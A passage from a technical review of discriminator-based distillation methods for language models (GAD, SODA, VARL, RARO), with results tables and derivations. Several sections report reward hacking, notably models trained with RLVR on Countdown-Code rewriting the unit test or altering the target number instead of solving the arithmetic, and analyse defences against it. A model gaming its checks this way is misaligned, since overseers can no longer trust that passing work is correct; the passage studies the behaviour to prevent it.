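| 7B, policy skips the warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| 7B, discriminator skips the warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |
| 3B, full GAD | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| 3B, ordinary classifier loss | 47.9 | 46.4 |
| 3B, with a 7B discriminator | 47.8 | 46.9 |

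Without the discriminator's warm-up, GAD did slightly worse than SFT alone. Ye and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between the two networks, which left the discriminator unable to give useful feedback. When the policy's warm-up was omitted instead, the discriminator could easily tell the policy's text from the teacher's.

The result for the loss is harder to explain. The ideal log-odds of an ordinary classifier also equal ln u, so after GRPO's normalisation the two losses should train the policy identically. The gap of 1.0 to 1.5 points must come from how real networks learn. One possible reason is that an ordinary classifier must get the level of its scores right for every prompt, while the pairwise loss depends only on the differences between scores. The larger discriminator also did worse, although Bou and colleagues found that larger ones generally helped.

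Ye and colleagues then tested a fixed discriminator. They trained the policy by SFT for one epoch, froze it, trained the discriminator on its responses for two epochs, and used that discriminator as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps the policy began reward hacking, with responses of up to 1,300 tokens. GAD, which keeps training the discriminator, ran for thousands of steps without this failure. Wiliński and colleagues saw the same contrast with their eight-feature discriminator, so there is good evidence that refitting the discriminator prevents the worst of the reward hacking. GAD's longer answers suggest that some pressure towards length remains.

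The test doesn't show that a frozen discriminator must fail. In theory, a reward of ln(P/π_ref) recovers the expert exactly if the KL penalty towards the reference model has weight 1. GAD's penalty had a weight of 0.001, applied to normalised scores, so almost nothing stopped the policy from moving far from the responses the discriminator was trained on.

### Training the discriminator on older responses

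GAD's discriminator trains only on responses from the latest policy. Ma and colleagues, at Meta, argued in September 2026 that this makes the reward keep shifting during training. Once the policy stops producing some bad response, that response disappears from the discriminator's training data. The discriminator may then stop penalising it, which can let the policy drift back. Scialom and colleagues had kept older samples in ColdGANs for the same reason.

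In the Meta version, half of each discriminator batch comes from a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons, which covers about 16 training steps. The policy still trains only on fresh responses. The ideal score becomes ln(P/q) plus a constant, where q is an even mixture of the current policy and recent policies.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the effect with two kinds of response, A and B. The expert gives A 80 percent of the time and B 20 percent, and the current policy does the opposite, so the ideal scores of A and B differ by 2.77. If the pool contains A and B equally often, the difference falls to 2.01. The pool would not affect training in this example, because GRPO's normalisation turns either gap into the same update. Ma and colleagues note elsewhere that the pool matters only when it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing, which requires at least three kinds of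 response.

The pooled version beat GAD in all 24 combinations of two policies, three judges and four test sets, with average gains of 1.0 to 2.0 points. This is fairly good evidence that the pool helps, because both methods started from the same warm-up checkpoints and used the same amount of discriminator training. However, the 24 comparisons are not independent, since they share prompts and models.

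The evidence for forgetting is weaker. Ma and colleagues tracked how often the discriminator scored the expert's response above a fresh one from the policy. In 748 updates of one run, the discriminator's accuracy fell below one half six times with GAD and once with the pooled version. Such a dip means that the policy briefly fooled the discriminator more often than not, which can happen without forgetting. A direct test would check whether the discriminator still recognises bad responses that the policy stopped producing long ago. A pool that covers only 16 steps would offer little protection against forgetting those. The pool may instead help by averaging over several recent policies, which makes the reward less sensitive to any one of them.

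GAD's discriminator averaged 89 percent accuracy in that run. If the policy matched the expert, accuracy would be 50 percent, so the game was far from its saddle point for most of training.

### Differences within a group of responses

Cui and colleagues identify a different weakness. GRPO learns only from differences among the policy's own responses to a prompt, but the pairwise loss never compares them with each other. They prove that, with the average score of the policy's responses and the score of the expert's response held fixed, the loss is lowest when all the policy's responses score the same.

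An ideal discriminator would still separate them, because ln u varies between responses wherever the policy differs from the expert. But with one expert response per prompt, a real discriminator can learn to recognise that response and give all others similarly low scores. Cui and colleagues measured how often this happened when training a 3B model. In about 8.5 percent of groups, the spread of scores was less than 15 percent of the spread over the whole batch. When they added 5 percent noise to the scores, a different response scored highest in about one group in eight.

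The remedy adds a penalty that pushes each group's scores towards the spacing of a bell curve, then stretches the larger differences before GRPO uses them. It beat GAD in all 16 comparisons with GPT-5-Chat as the expert, by 1.5 points on average. The weakness is real, but it is less clear that correcting it explains the gain. The penalty alone lowered the 3B model's LMSYS score from 48.4 to 47.5 after one adversarial epoch, and raised it from 48.5 to 49.6 after two. The penalty also conflicts with the game's goal, because when the policy matches the expert, all its responses should get the same score.

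### SODA: comparing with the original model once

In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (April 2026) argued that adversarial training is unstable, resource-intensive and unnecessary. Their method samples one response per prompt from the policy before any training, then trains the policy with three epochs of SFT and one epoch of DPO. The DPO stage uses the expert's response as the preferred one and the original model's response as the rejected one.

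This resembles a single round of SPIN, except that the rejected responses come from the original model π₀ and the log-ratios are relative to the SFT model. The ideal result of the DPO stage is

π ∝ π_SFT · (P/π₀)^(1/β)

which is generally not the expert. Even if SFT had already reached the expert, DPO would push the policy past it, further from the original model. SODA used β = 0.1, so the ratio enters to the tenth power, and only the short training keeps the policy from going to that extreme. Like the fixed reward of Sun and van der Schaar, SODA exaggerates the difference between a better and a worse model.

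SODA matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, with an average gain of 0.9 points. The comparison is not controlled. Chen, Wang and colleagues copied GAD's scores from the original paper, where the policy sampled its test responses at a temperature of 0.8, while SODA's policy always took the most likely token. SODA also had three epochs of SFT, compared with one for GAD. Still, the results show that a much simpler method can reach roughly the same scores on this test.

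The evidence on training time and memory is stronger. Training the 7B model on eight H100 cards took about 4 hours with SODA and 40 with GAD, and SODA used 27 percent less memory per card. Chen, Wang and colleagues make general arguments that adversarial training is unstable, but they did not measure instability in GAD, and Ye and colleagues reported stable runs.

One experiment seems to contradict the case for fresh negative examples. When Chen, Wang and colleagues replaced the rejected responses with new ones from the partly trained policy, the 3B Qwen model's score fell from 49.2 to 48.5 with a refresh at step 100 and to 47.8 at step 200. They attribute the drop to the newer responses no longer being clearly worse than the expert's. Another possible cause is DPO's fixed reference, the SFT model. If the policy already matched the expert, new pairs would contain no preference, and DPO would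 pull the policy back towards that reference. SPIN avoids this by replacing the reference in every round, and GAD's penalty is too weak for the pull to matter. The result therefore applies to DPO with a fixed reference, and doesn't show that a co-trained discriminator is useless. Rejected responses from a different model also did worse, at 48.0, so it does help to train against the policy's own habits.

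### Rubrics in place of a discriminator

Hong, Wang and colleagues object in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (first published in May 2026) that a discriminator's single score shows how good a response is but not what it lacks. In their method, ROPD, the expert model reads four of its own answers to a prompt and eight from the policy. It then writes a rubric of 4 to 12 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the solution factorises an expression correctly, and weights them by importance. The expert model checks each of the policy's answers against the rubric without being told where the answer came from. An answer's GRPO reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

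They trained Qwen3-4B on 17,000 math problems with GPT-5.2 as the expert. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on AIME 2024 and 2025, two competition exams. In thinking mode, the model reasons at length before it answers.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024, thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.2 | 20.8 | 70.4 |
| GAD | 27.5 | 23.3 | 70.7 |
| Single grade from GPT-5.2 | 62.5 | 56.6 | 72.5 |
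| ROPD | 65.0 | 58.8 | 75.4 |

GAD did badly here, but the third row shows that its use of a single score was not the main reason. Training with a single grade from GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on AIME 2024, and the rubric added only 2.5 more. The larger difference is that GAD learns from stored answers, whereas both of the other methods have GPT-5.2 read the policy's work throughout training, and GPT-5.2 can usually tell whether a solution is correct. Hong and colleagues estimate that ROPD's calls to GPT-5.2 cost about $1,500 for a full training run.

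They suggest that the policy started so far behind the expert that GAD's discriminator could tell their answers apart too easily, and so gave all the policy's answers similar scores. They call this explanation plausible but don't report the discriminator's scores. In thinking mode, the policy started much closer to GPT-5.2, which solves 80.8 percent of the 2024 problems, but GAD still gained only 0.2 points, while ROPD gained 5.0. A simpler explanation is that a wrong solution can look very much like the expert's, so a discriminator that learns to recognise the expert's writing may do little to help the policy get the answer right.

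## VARL: combining a discriminator with a correctness check

A verifier, such as a set of unit tests, can catch wrong solutions that look like the expert's, but it checks only correctness. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a response a reward of 1 if it passes the verifier and 0 otherwise, so the policy can pass in ways that no person would choose. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues at MIT, July 2026) describes VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), which combines the verifier's signal with a discriminator's.

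### Multiplying the two rewards

VARL's reward for a response y to a prompt x is

V(x, y) · D(φ(y), x)

where V is the verifier's 0 or 1 and D is the discriminator's probability that the response came from the demonstrations, which people usually wrote. The function φ, called the feature map, selects the part of the response that the discriminator reads. The verifier acts as a gate. A response that fails earns 0 however human it looks, and a response that passes earns D.

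An alternative is to add the two rewards. Suppose the policy finds a trick that fools the verifier, but the discriminator gives it D = 0.05. An honest attempt gets D = 0.5 whether or not it works.

| Response | V + D | V · D |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest but wrong | 0.5 | 0 |
| Trick | 1.05 | 0.05 |

Adding the two scores gives the trick 70 percent of the full reward, twice as much as an honest failure, while multiplying them gives it only 10 percent. Damani and colleagues tried both versions and found little difference on bug fixing, but addition did much worse on a task with a flawed verifier.

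Adding the discriminator's reward to the task reward can still work when the discriminator's reward is large enough. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to accompany a live melody with chords. When rewarded only for harmony, the policy repeated a few simple chords, even with a KL penalty. They added GAIL's reward, −ln(1 − D), from a discriminator that reads only the chords, and the accompaniment became more varied. This reward has no upper limit, so in principle it can outweigh whatever the policy gains by repeating chords.

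Damani and colleagues say the gate makes resemblance secondary to correctness. This is true of any single response, since a correct one always earns more than an incorrect one, but not of the policy as a whole. A policy's expected reward is its pass rate times the average D of the responses that pass. A policy that passes 60 percent of the time with an average D of 0.5 therefore earns 0.30, more than the 0.27 earned by one that passes 90 percent of the time with an average D of 0.3.

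### Why the discriminator sees only correct outputs

VARL's discriminator trains on demonstrations and on policy responses that passed the verifier. Its score for a failed response would have no effect, because the gate multiplies that score by 0. Including failures would also let the discriminator distinguish policy responses from demonstrations by detecting errors, which the verifier already does.

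Removing failed responses from the discriminator's training data also gives a much clearer signal about which correct responses the policy overuses. Suppose only a tenth of the policy's responses pass. If the discriminator trained on all of them, each passing response would make up a tenth as large a share of the policy examples, so its density ratio would be ten times as large. With the failures removed, two correct responses with density ratios of 0.625 and 4 get D values of 0.385 and 0.8. They would get 0.86 and 0.98 if the failures were included.

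The paper's formula for the expected reward omits this restriction. It multiplies the pass rate by the average of D over all the policy's responses, when the average should cover only those that pass. If half the responses pass, with D = 0.8 for those and 0.2 for the rest, the true expected reward is 0.4, but the formula gives 0.25. The error doesn't affect training, because the training procedure computes the reward correctly.

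Several other measures keep the two networks in balance. After its 20-step warm-up, the discriminator pauses training whenever its accuracy on the latest batch reaches 80 percent. Wu, Brade and colleagues similarly paused their discriminator until the policy had begun to fool it. Half of the policy examples VARL's discriminator sees are recent, and the other half are sampled at random from all the policy's outputs that passed the correctness check. This sample goes back further than the pool that Ma and colleagues added to GAD. VARL's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so unlike GAD's, it keeps the size of the mismatch.

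### Choosing what to compare

A discriminator can identify a text's author from trivial habits, which led Sun and van der Schaar to avoid the adversarial game. The feature map addresses this problem. Damani and colleagues tested this on story writing. When the discriminator read the full stories, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories swung between long and short during training, and the policy received a lower reward from the verifier.

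In the main version, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite describes each story under five headings (plot, characters, coherence, style, and engagement and originality), using at most three sentences for each. The discriminator sees only these descriptions. They include judgements of quality as well as style, so the discriminator can also learn how well people write. The descriptions are richer than the eight numbers that Wiliński and colleagues used, but they depend on another model's interpretation of the story.

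For the two programming tasks, the feature map φ removes only the reasoning that the policy writes before its answer. The human bug fixes include no reasoning, so a discriminator given the policy's reasoning would immediately identify the author. However, the discriminator does not directly train whatever φ removes, so a policy can match the expert's features perfectly and still differ from the expert in everything else.

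### What using D as the reward minimises

VARL could have passed D through some other function g before multiplying. Damani and colleagues want the average of g(D) to be positive, because a negative average would penalise the policy for being correct. With the log-odds, for example, a working bug fix with D = 0.2 would earn −1.39, less than the 0 earned by a broken one.

Another aim is to keep each reward bounded. If the expert is 10,000 times as likely as the policy to give some response, a reward equal to the square root of the density ratio u would be 100, and that response could dominate the update. With D as the reward, it would get just under 1.

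An appendix to the paper works through four choices of g, assuming an ideal discriminator. In the table, M is the equal mixture of expert and policy, (P + π)/2. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the divergence that the policy step reduces with D fixed.

| Reward | In terms of u | Average reward under the policy | Range | Divergence reduced with D fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln(D/(1 − D)) | ln u | −KL(π \|\| P) | unbounded | reverse KL |
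| −ln(1 − D) | ln(1 + u) | ln 2 − KL(π \|\| M) | above 0 | Jensen-Shannon |
| √(D/(1 − D)) | √u | 1 − squared Hellinger | above 0 | squared Hellinger |
| D | u/(1 + u) | ½ − ¼ Vincze-Le Cam | 0 to 1 | KL(P \|\| M) |

Only D meets both conditions. The Vincze-Le Cam divergence in its row is

Σ (P − π)² / (P + π)

and it is 0.249 in the Friday example. *On f-Divergences* (2018) gives an equivalent definition, twice the chi-squared divergence from the expert to M. Since the average of D is ½ minus a quarter of this divergence, Damani and colleagues conclude that using D as the reward minimises it.

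That conclusion lets D change along with the policy, but the policy step holds D fixed. A short derivation, which the paper doesn't contain, shows what the step does when there is no verifier and the discriminator is optimal:

KL(P||M) = Σ P ln P − Σ P ln((P + π)/2)

∂KL(P||M)/∂π(y) = −P(y)/(P(y) + π(y)) = −D(y)

∇KL(P||M) = −Σ D(y) ∇π(y) = −∇E_π[D], with D held fixed

Raising the average of D therefore lowers the KL divergence from the expert to the equal mixture. The reward would have to be D² to follow the gradient of the Vincze-Le Cam divergence, because each response contributes πP/(P + π) to the average, and the derivative of that term is D².

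This agrees with *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, which shows that when the two networks train on different divergences, the generator's update determines which divergence the training reduces. The discriminator's loss corresponds to a third divergence. According to *On surrogate loss functions and f-divergences*, the logistic loss, which VARL uses, gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence, while a least-squares loss would give the Vincze-Le Cam divergence.

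Both KL(P||M) and Vincze-Le Cam are zero only when the policy matches the expert, so the distinction matters only for a policy that falls short. It can then reverse the preference between two policies, as it does for the driver who has to pass a tree:

| Setting | Vincze-Le Cam | KL(P \|\| M) |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Committed | 0.63 | 0.14 |

Vincze-Le Cam favours the hesitant driver and KL(P||M) favours the committed one, so VARL's reward is more mode-seeking than the paper's analysis implies. This is partly because the reward is bounded. A response that the policy has almost stopped giving can earn at most 1, only twice what it earns at a match.

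With the verifier restored, a policy whose correct responses match the expert's receives a reward of ½ for each correct response and 0 for each failure. It can then raise its reward only by passing the verifier more often. Real training only approximates this, because VARL deliberately pauses its discriminator before it becomes optimal.

Damani and colleagues used D in all their experiments, so the failures of the other three rewards are untested predictions. The closest evidence is the success of DAIL, a reward that Chirra and colleagues discovered, equal to D times a second factor between 0 and 1. But the second factor mainly cuts the reward for poor behaviour, so DAIL's success may not be due to its being bounded.

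### Fixing bugs with small edits

The first experiment used 22,000 faulty Python programs for training and 500 for testing. Each program was a programming competition submission and came with unit tests and a human-written fix. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Damani and colleagues compared VARL with the original model, SFT, RLVR and VARL without the verifier. They measured accuracy (the share of programs that pass every test) and edit size (the number of tokens inserted or deleted).

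VARL raised accuracy from 50 to 65 percent, about the same as RLVR. But RLVR tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to, while VARL's edit sizes closely followed those of the human fixes.

One of the paper's examples is a program with two mistakes. It stores the result of Python's sort command, which returns nothing, and it uses ^ for powers, though ^ means something else in Python. The SFT model corrected only the powers. The RLVR model wrote a new program that used a different, incorrect method. VARL corrected both mistakes and changed almost nothing else.

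The version without the verifier made edits as small as SFT's, but its accuracy did not improve. In theory it should have, because an ideal discriminator would give a score near 0 to any fix that doesn't work, as long as the human fixes do. The real discriminator evidently learned to recognize human-looking edits but not to tell whether the program runs correctly. The size of an edit is visible in the text, but finding a remaining bug can require working through the program step by step. The result may depend on the task, since Bou and colleagues improved accuracy with a discriminator alone.

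If the only goal were smaller edits, a trainer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each changed token, but the experiment doesn't include that baseline. VARL's advantage would be that nobody has to specify the desired property in advance. However, the experiment measures only one property, so it can't show how many others VARL learned.

### Stories that win without sounding alike

The second experiment used 25,000 popular Reddit stories, each written in response to a prompt, and a Llama-3.1-8B model already trained on them with SFT. Stories have no correct answer, so the "verifier" was Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, which compared the policy's story with the human one and returned 1 if it rated the policy's higher. GPT-5.5 made the comparison in the final evaluation, with different instructions, which reduces the risk of giving a high score to a policy that has only learned to satisfy the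 judge used in training.

VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 percent. RLVR scored slightly higher, but its stories were less varied. Damani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label 200 stories from each model on 15 features, such as genre, tone and pacing. They measured how evenly each model's stories were spread over the labels (entropy) and how far the label frequencies were from those of human stories (total variation). RLVR did worst on both measures. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 percent of the human ones, and about 30 percent were overwritten, compared with almost none from any other method. VARL stayed much closer to the human frequencies.

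SFT lowered the win rate, and its stories often lost coherence and fell into repetitive loops. Training with the discriminator alone kept the stories close to the human distribution but barely raised the win rate.

A simpler way to preserve human style is to run RLVR with a KL penalty towards the SFT model. Damani and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. A stronger penalty kept the stories more human-like but limited the gain in win rate, and none of the three weights brought them as close to the human distribution as VARL did.

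As with TextGAIL, variety across prompts doesn't show whether the model could still answer one prompt in several ways. The features also overlap with the descriptions the discriminator received during training, so the test shows that VARL matched roughly what it was trained to match.

### Demonstrations as a guard against a flawed verifier

The third experiment used a task from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) that was designed to make cheating easy. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and must reach the target by arithmetic, using each number once.

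The model receives two files, one for its solution and one containing the test, and returns both. It can therefore pass by solving the problem or by rewriting the test to accept anything. An experimenter can still check the solution against the original problem, and so can count the hacks exactly.

Khalifa and colleagues found that a few bad demonstrations can lead a model to hack after RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on demonstrations from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2 percent of which contained hacks. The model almost never hacked after SFT, but RLVR then raised its hacking rate to over 96 percent. With RLVR alone, the same model learned to solve the task without hacking.

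Damani and colleagues made the experiment harder by using 15,000 demonstrations, 10 percent of which were hacks. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by SFT, then continued training from that model. Under RLVR, the model stopped doing the arithmetic and rewrote the test instead. VARL raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 percent, nearly matching a model trained directly on the true reward, and produced hacks in about 1 percent of responses. SFT and training with the discriminator alone produced few hacks but hardly improved accuracy.

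This count may have missed one kind of cheating. When Khalifa and colleagues trained the same 3B model by RLVR without SFT, it always cheated by changing the target number in the solution file. VARL's measure runs the model's solution file against the original test, so it could miss this change unless it also restores the original target. The 7B model that had learned from demonstrations nearly always rewrote the test instead, so the effect on VARL's figures is probably small.

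A KL penalty towards the SFT model did not prevent hacking, which stayed above 96 percent at all three weights. Damani and colleagues say this is because the penalty works on tokens, whereas hacking is a property of the whole response. But the expected token penalties add up to the KL divergence over whole responses, so a simpler explanation is that the penalty was too small. If the SFT model hacks once in 100 responses, a policy that always hacks has a KL divergence of about 4.6 from it. At the largest weight, 0.01, the penalty is 0.046, while passing every time instead of a fifth of the time raises the average reward by 0.8.

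The density ratio suggests why the discriminator worked better. Suppose 10 percent of the demonstrations are hacks and the discriminator is ideal. Its scores then depend on how common hacks are among the policy's passing responses:

| Hacks among passing responses | Reward for a hack | Reward for an honest solution | Average for an honest attempt if one in five succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
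| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |

While honest attempts rarely succeed, hacking gets more reward on average until hacks make up about 60 percent of the passing responses. As the policy gets better at arithmetic, that threshold falls. This fits the training run, where hacking rose around step 30 and soon fell back to almost nothing.

The final rate is lower than this calculation predicts. To match the demonstrations, even a policy that always solved the problem would need a tenth of its passing responses to be hacks. Below that level, an ideal discriminator would reward hacks more than honest solutions. The stored samples may explain the difference. They still include hacks from around step 30, so the discriminator still associates hacking with the policy after the policy has mostly stopped hacking.

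Some outside information of this kind is necessary. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that no method relying only on the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. They compare two possible worlds in which the verifier accepts the same responses, but the correct responses in one are the hacks in the other. Training produces the same record in both, so any correction that reduces hacks in one world reduces correct answers in the other. They distinguish the two worlds by auditing some of the accepted responses to check whether they are correct.

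Demonstrations are weaker evidence than audits because they show only what the expert tends to write. VARL's protection against hacking depends on the expert hacking less often than the policy would. If most of the demonstrations had been hacks, the same discriminator would have rewarded hacking.

Simpler defences can work when hacks are easy to detect. Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the demonstrations before SFT, and their 7B model then didn't hack during RLVR and reached a true accuracy of about 78 percent, the highest of any defence they tried. That might not have been enough for VARL's 3B model, which learned to hack under RLVR even without bad demonstrations. Lowering the reward whenever a response altered the files also worked, and only required comparing the files before and after. A discriminator is more useful when nobody knows in advance what the hack will look like.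 Countdown-Code doesn't test this case, because its few ways to cheat are already known.

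## RARO and RAL: learning to reason from expert answers alone

VARL needs a verifier, and many tasks have none. Expert answers are easier to find, but they rarely include the reasoning behind them. Published proofs leave out the failed attempts, for example, and poems come without the poet's notes. Language models do much better on hard problems when they write out their reasoning before answering, so a trainer who has only expert answers must teach the model to reason without examples of the reasoning. RARO (November 2025) and RAL (October 2026) attempt this with a discriminator that reads only the answers.

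### The likelihood of an answer when the reasoning is hidden

The policy now writes a trace z and then an answer a. The probability that it answers question q with a is

π(a|q) = Σ π(z|q) · π(a|q, z)

where the sum runs over every trace the policy could write. SFT on the expert's answers would maximise the logarithm of this sum, which is far too long to compute. Sampling a few traces doesn't give an unbiased estimate either, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms. Suppose half the traces are sound and give the expert's answer a probability of 0.9, while the other half are flawed and give it 0.001. The answer's true probability is about 0.45, with a logarithm of −0.80. The average of the two logarithms is −3.51.

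*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) maximises that average as a lower bound. It tightens the bound by averaging the probabilities from several traces before taking the logarithm, which gives −2.15 with two traces in this example. Each update rewards traces that make the expert's answer likely and trains the policy to write that answer after whatever trace it sampled.

In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) object to training on the right answer after every trace. If a flawed trace ends with 7 apples and the right answer is 6, the policy learns to write 6 anyway, and its answers stop following from its reasoning. Their method, VeriFree, maximises the probability of the right answer instead of its logarithm. Samples give an unbiased estimate of this probability, and flawed traces automatically get little weight. For any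 single question, the gradient points in the same direction as that of the log-likelihood, because ∇ln π = ∇π/π, so the long sum is less of a barrier than it first appears.

VeriFree works well when answers are short. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark, a 1.7B-parameter model scored 46.9 percent with VeriFree and 47.0 percent with a second language model as verifier. But if each token of a 100-token answer has probability one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so the reward is almost zero. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that probability rewards stopped working on long answers for this reason, while log-probability rewards worked on both long and short answers. Both kinds of reward still depend on the expert's exact words, so a trace that leads to a different but equally good poem may earn very little reward.

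A discriminator avoids the sum over traces. To train it, we sample a trace and an answer from the policy, discard the trace, and compare the answer with the expert's. We now know neither density in the ratio, as with the image generators in f-GAN, but the discriminator needs only samples. The policy step needs the joint log-probability of the sampled trace and answer, which is an ordinary sum over tokens. Two traces that end in the same answer get the same reward, even if they differ in quality.

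### RARO's reward gradient

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, start from maximum likelihood and derive a game. They look for the reward whose best policy makes the expert's answers most likely. As in the derivation of SPIN, the best policy π_r for a reward r(a, q), with a KL penalty of weight β towards a reference model π_ref, satisfies

ln π_r = ln π_ref + r/β − ln Z

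The first term is fixed, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The gradient of ln Z is the gradient of Z divided by Z, which works out as the average of ∇r/β over the answers of π_r. Averaging over the expert's answers therefore gives

∇E_expert[ln π_r] = (1/β) · ( E_expert[∇r] − E_π_r[∇r] )

The update raises the reward of the expert's answers and lowers the reward of the policy's. Training uses the current policy in place of π_r. If the three responses in the Friday example each have their own reward and β = 1, the gradient is the expert's probabilities minus the policy's: −0.3 for "Yes, gladly", +0.3 for "Yes, probably" and 0 for "No, sorry". Training this way minimises forward KL, as SFT does, but without computing any likelihoods. The fixed reference doesn't limit the policy here, because the reward grows until it offsets the penalty for moving away from the reference.

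Cai and colleagues then set r to the probability that a critic labels the answer "expert". The critic is a language model that reasons before giving its label, so it also learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The formula for the gradient still holds, but the reward must now lie between 0 and 1, which changes what the critic learns. The most accurate critic always answers "expert" when the density ratio is above 1 and "policy" when it is below 1. The game then measures total variation, as in SPIN with a linear loss. In the Friday example, the total variation is 0.3 and the most accurate critic is right 65 percent of the time.

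Such a critic indicates only whether the ratio is above or below 1. The answer "Yes, probably" earns the full reward whether the expert gives it four times as often as the policy or 1 percent more often. When the policy nearly matches the expert, tiny errors can flip a reward from 0 to 1. Cai and colleagues found the rewards noisy in this version, and explain that a critic facing a near-perfect policy can do no better than random guessing.

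### Comparing two answers, with the option of a tie

RARO's final critic reads the expert's answer and the policy's side by side, without being told which is which. It outputs 1 or 2 to pick the answer it judges to be the expert's, or "tie". On the mathematics tasks, the critic earns 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's. The policy earns 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie.

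A critic that maximises its reward will call a tie whenever it is less than 55 percent sure which answer is the expert's. Applied to the Friday example, with the ideal pairwise probabilities derived for GAD, this rule gives the policy an average reward of 0.30 for "Yes, gladly", 0.84 for "Yes, probably" and 0.56 for "No, sorry". These rewards rank the answers in the same order as the density ratios. If the policy matched the expert, the critic would call every comparison a tie and every answer would earn 0.6, so the policy would have nothing left to learn and there would be no random differences in reward to change it.

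One model serves as both policy and critic, which saves memory. Each batch mixes the model's answers with its verdicts, and a weight on each role's loss sets the balance. For DeepMath, a large set of mathematics problems, the critic's loss had eight times the weight of the policy's. Half the pairs given to the critic come from a store of all the policy's earlier answers.

The critic relies on the model's existing ability to check mathematics as well as on the demonstrations. Its prompt for mathematics is to identify the correct answer, with no mention of experts or policies. In one published example, it solves the integral in the question, gets π, and picks the answer that matches.

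Cai and colleagues removed the components one at a time, training a 1.5B model on DeepMath:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full RARO | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic sees one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason | 35.9% |
| No stored answers | 35.4% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the effects of sharing weights and of the tie option could be noise. The larger drops came with visible failures during training. Without reasoning, the critic labelled every pair a tie. The rewards encourage this, since a critic that can't be right more than 55 percent of the time does best by always choosing a tie, which earns 0.55. Without stored answers, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues think the policy was cycling through earlier ways of fooling the critic that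 it could no longer detect, until the critic again settled on ties.

### RARO's results

The experiments cover three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the solutions. For DeepMath, Cai and colleagues used only the final answers, not the example reasoning traces that come with the dataset. For poetry, the demonstrations are about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, and GPT-5 wrote a prompt for each. GPT-5 also judged how often the policy's poem was better than the original.

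| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry win rate, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT on answers | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| SFT on answers with added explanations | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| DPO, up to three rounds | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Likelihood reward | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RLVR | 57.7% | 66.2% | no verifier |

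RARO beat the best other verifier-free method by 13.7 points on Countdown, 8.2 on DeepMath and 19.1 on poetry. It trailed RLVR by 3.3 points on Countdown, and on DeepMath by 9.6 points with the 1.5B model, 6.7 with the 3B and 8.7 with the 7B. Each training step took 15 to 32 percent longer than with RLVR, and RARO needed more steps.

RARO's lead over SFT on Countdown depends on how many tokens the model can use to reason. The SFT model scored 40.7 percent at every token limit. RARO scored 33.1 percent with 256 tokens, matched SFT at 512, and reached 61.3 percent with 4,096. Its reasoning traces contain one attempted combination after another, each with a note on whether the result is too high or too low, and end when a combination works.

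DeepMath is a weaker test of learning without a verifier than Countdown. Each DeepMath question has one final answer, and the critic sees the expert's answer next to the policy's, so checking whether the two match would do most of what a verifier does. In Countdown, many different expressions make 24, so a correct answer may not match the expert's.

The likelihood baseline does poorly on poetry partly because of its design. One of its two variants gives a reward of −1, its minimum, to any answer with a probability below e⁻¹⁰. A 100-token poem falls below that threshold unless its tokens have an average probability of about 90 percent, so nearly every trace would have earned the same reward. The other variant has no minimum, and the table shows the better of the two.

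RARO's poetry result is also hard to interpret because no humans judged the poems and both players' rewards oscillated during training. In a published comparison of two poems about the dead, the critic's reasoning is barely coherent, and it calls one of them an "abstractus timeframe-filled poem".

After training, the critic can still help choose between answers. Using it to judge a knockout tournament among 16 of the policy's answers raised the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8 to 68.4 percent. At a saddle point, the critic would have rated every pair a tie, so the policy evidently hadn't matched the expert.

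### Step-level rewards from expert reasoning traces

If the expert's reasoning is available, the discriminator can score the steps as well. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a critic, called R-AIRL, that gives every token a probability of belonging to good reasoning. They count a policy's trace as good if its final answer agrees with the expert's and bad if it doesn't. They also use expert traces with deliberately inserted errors as bad examples.

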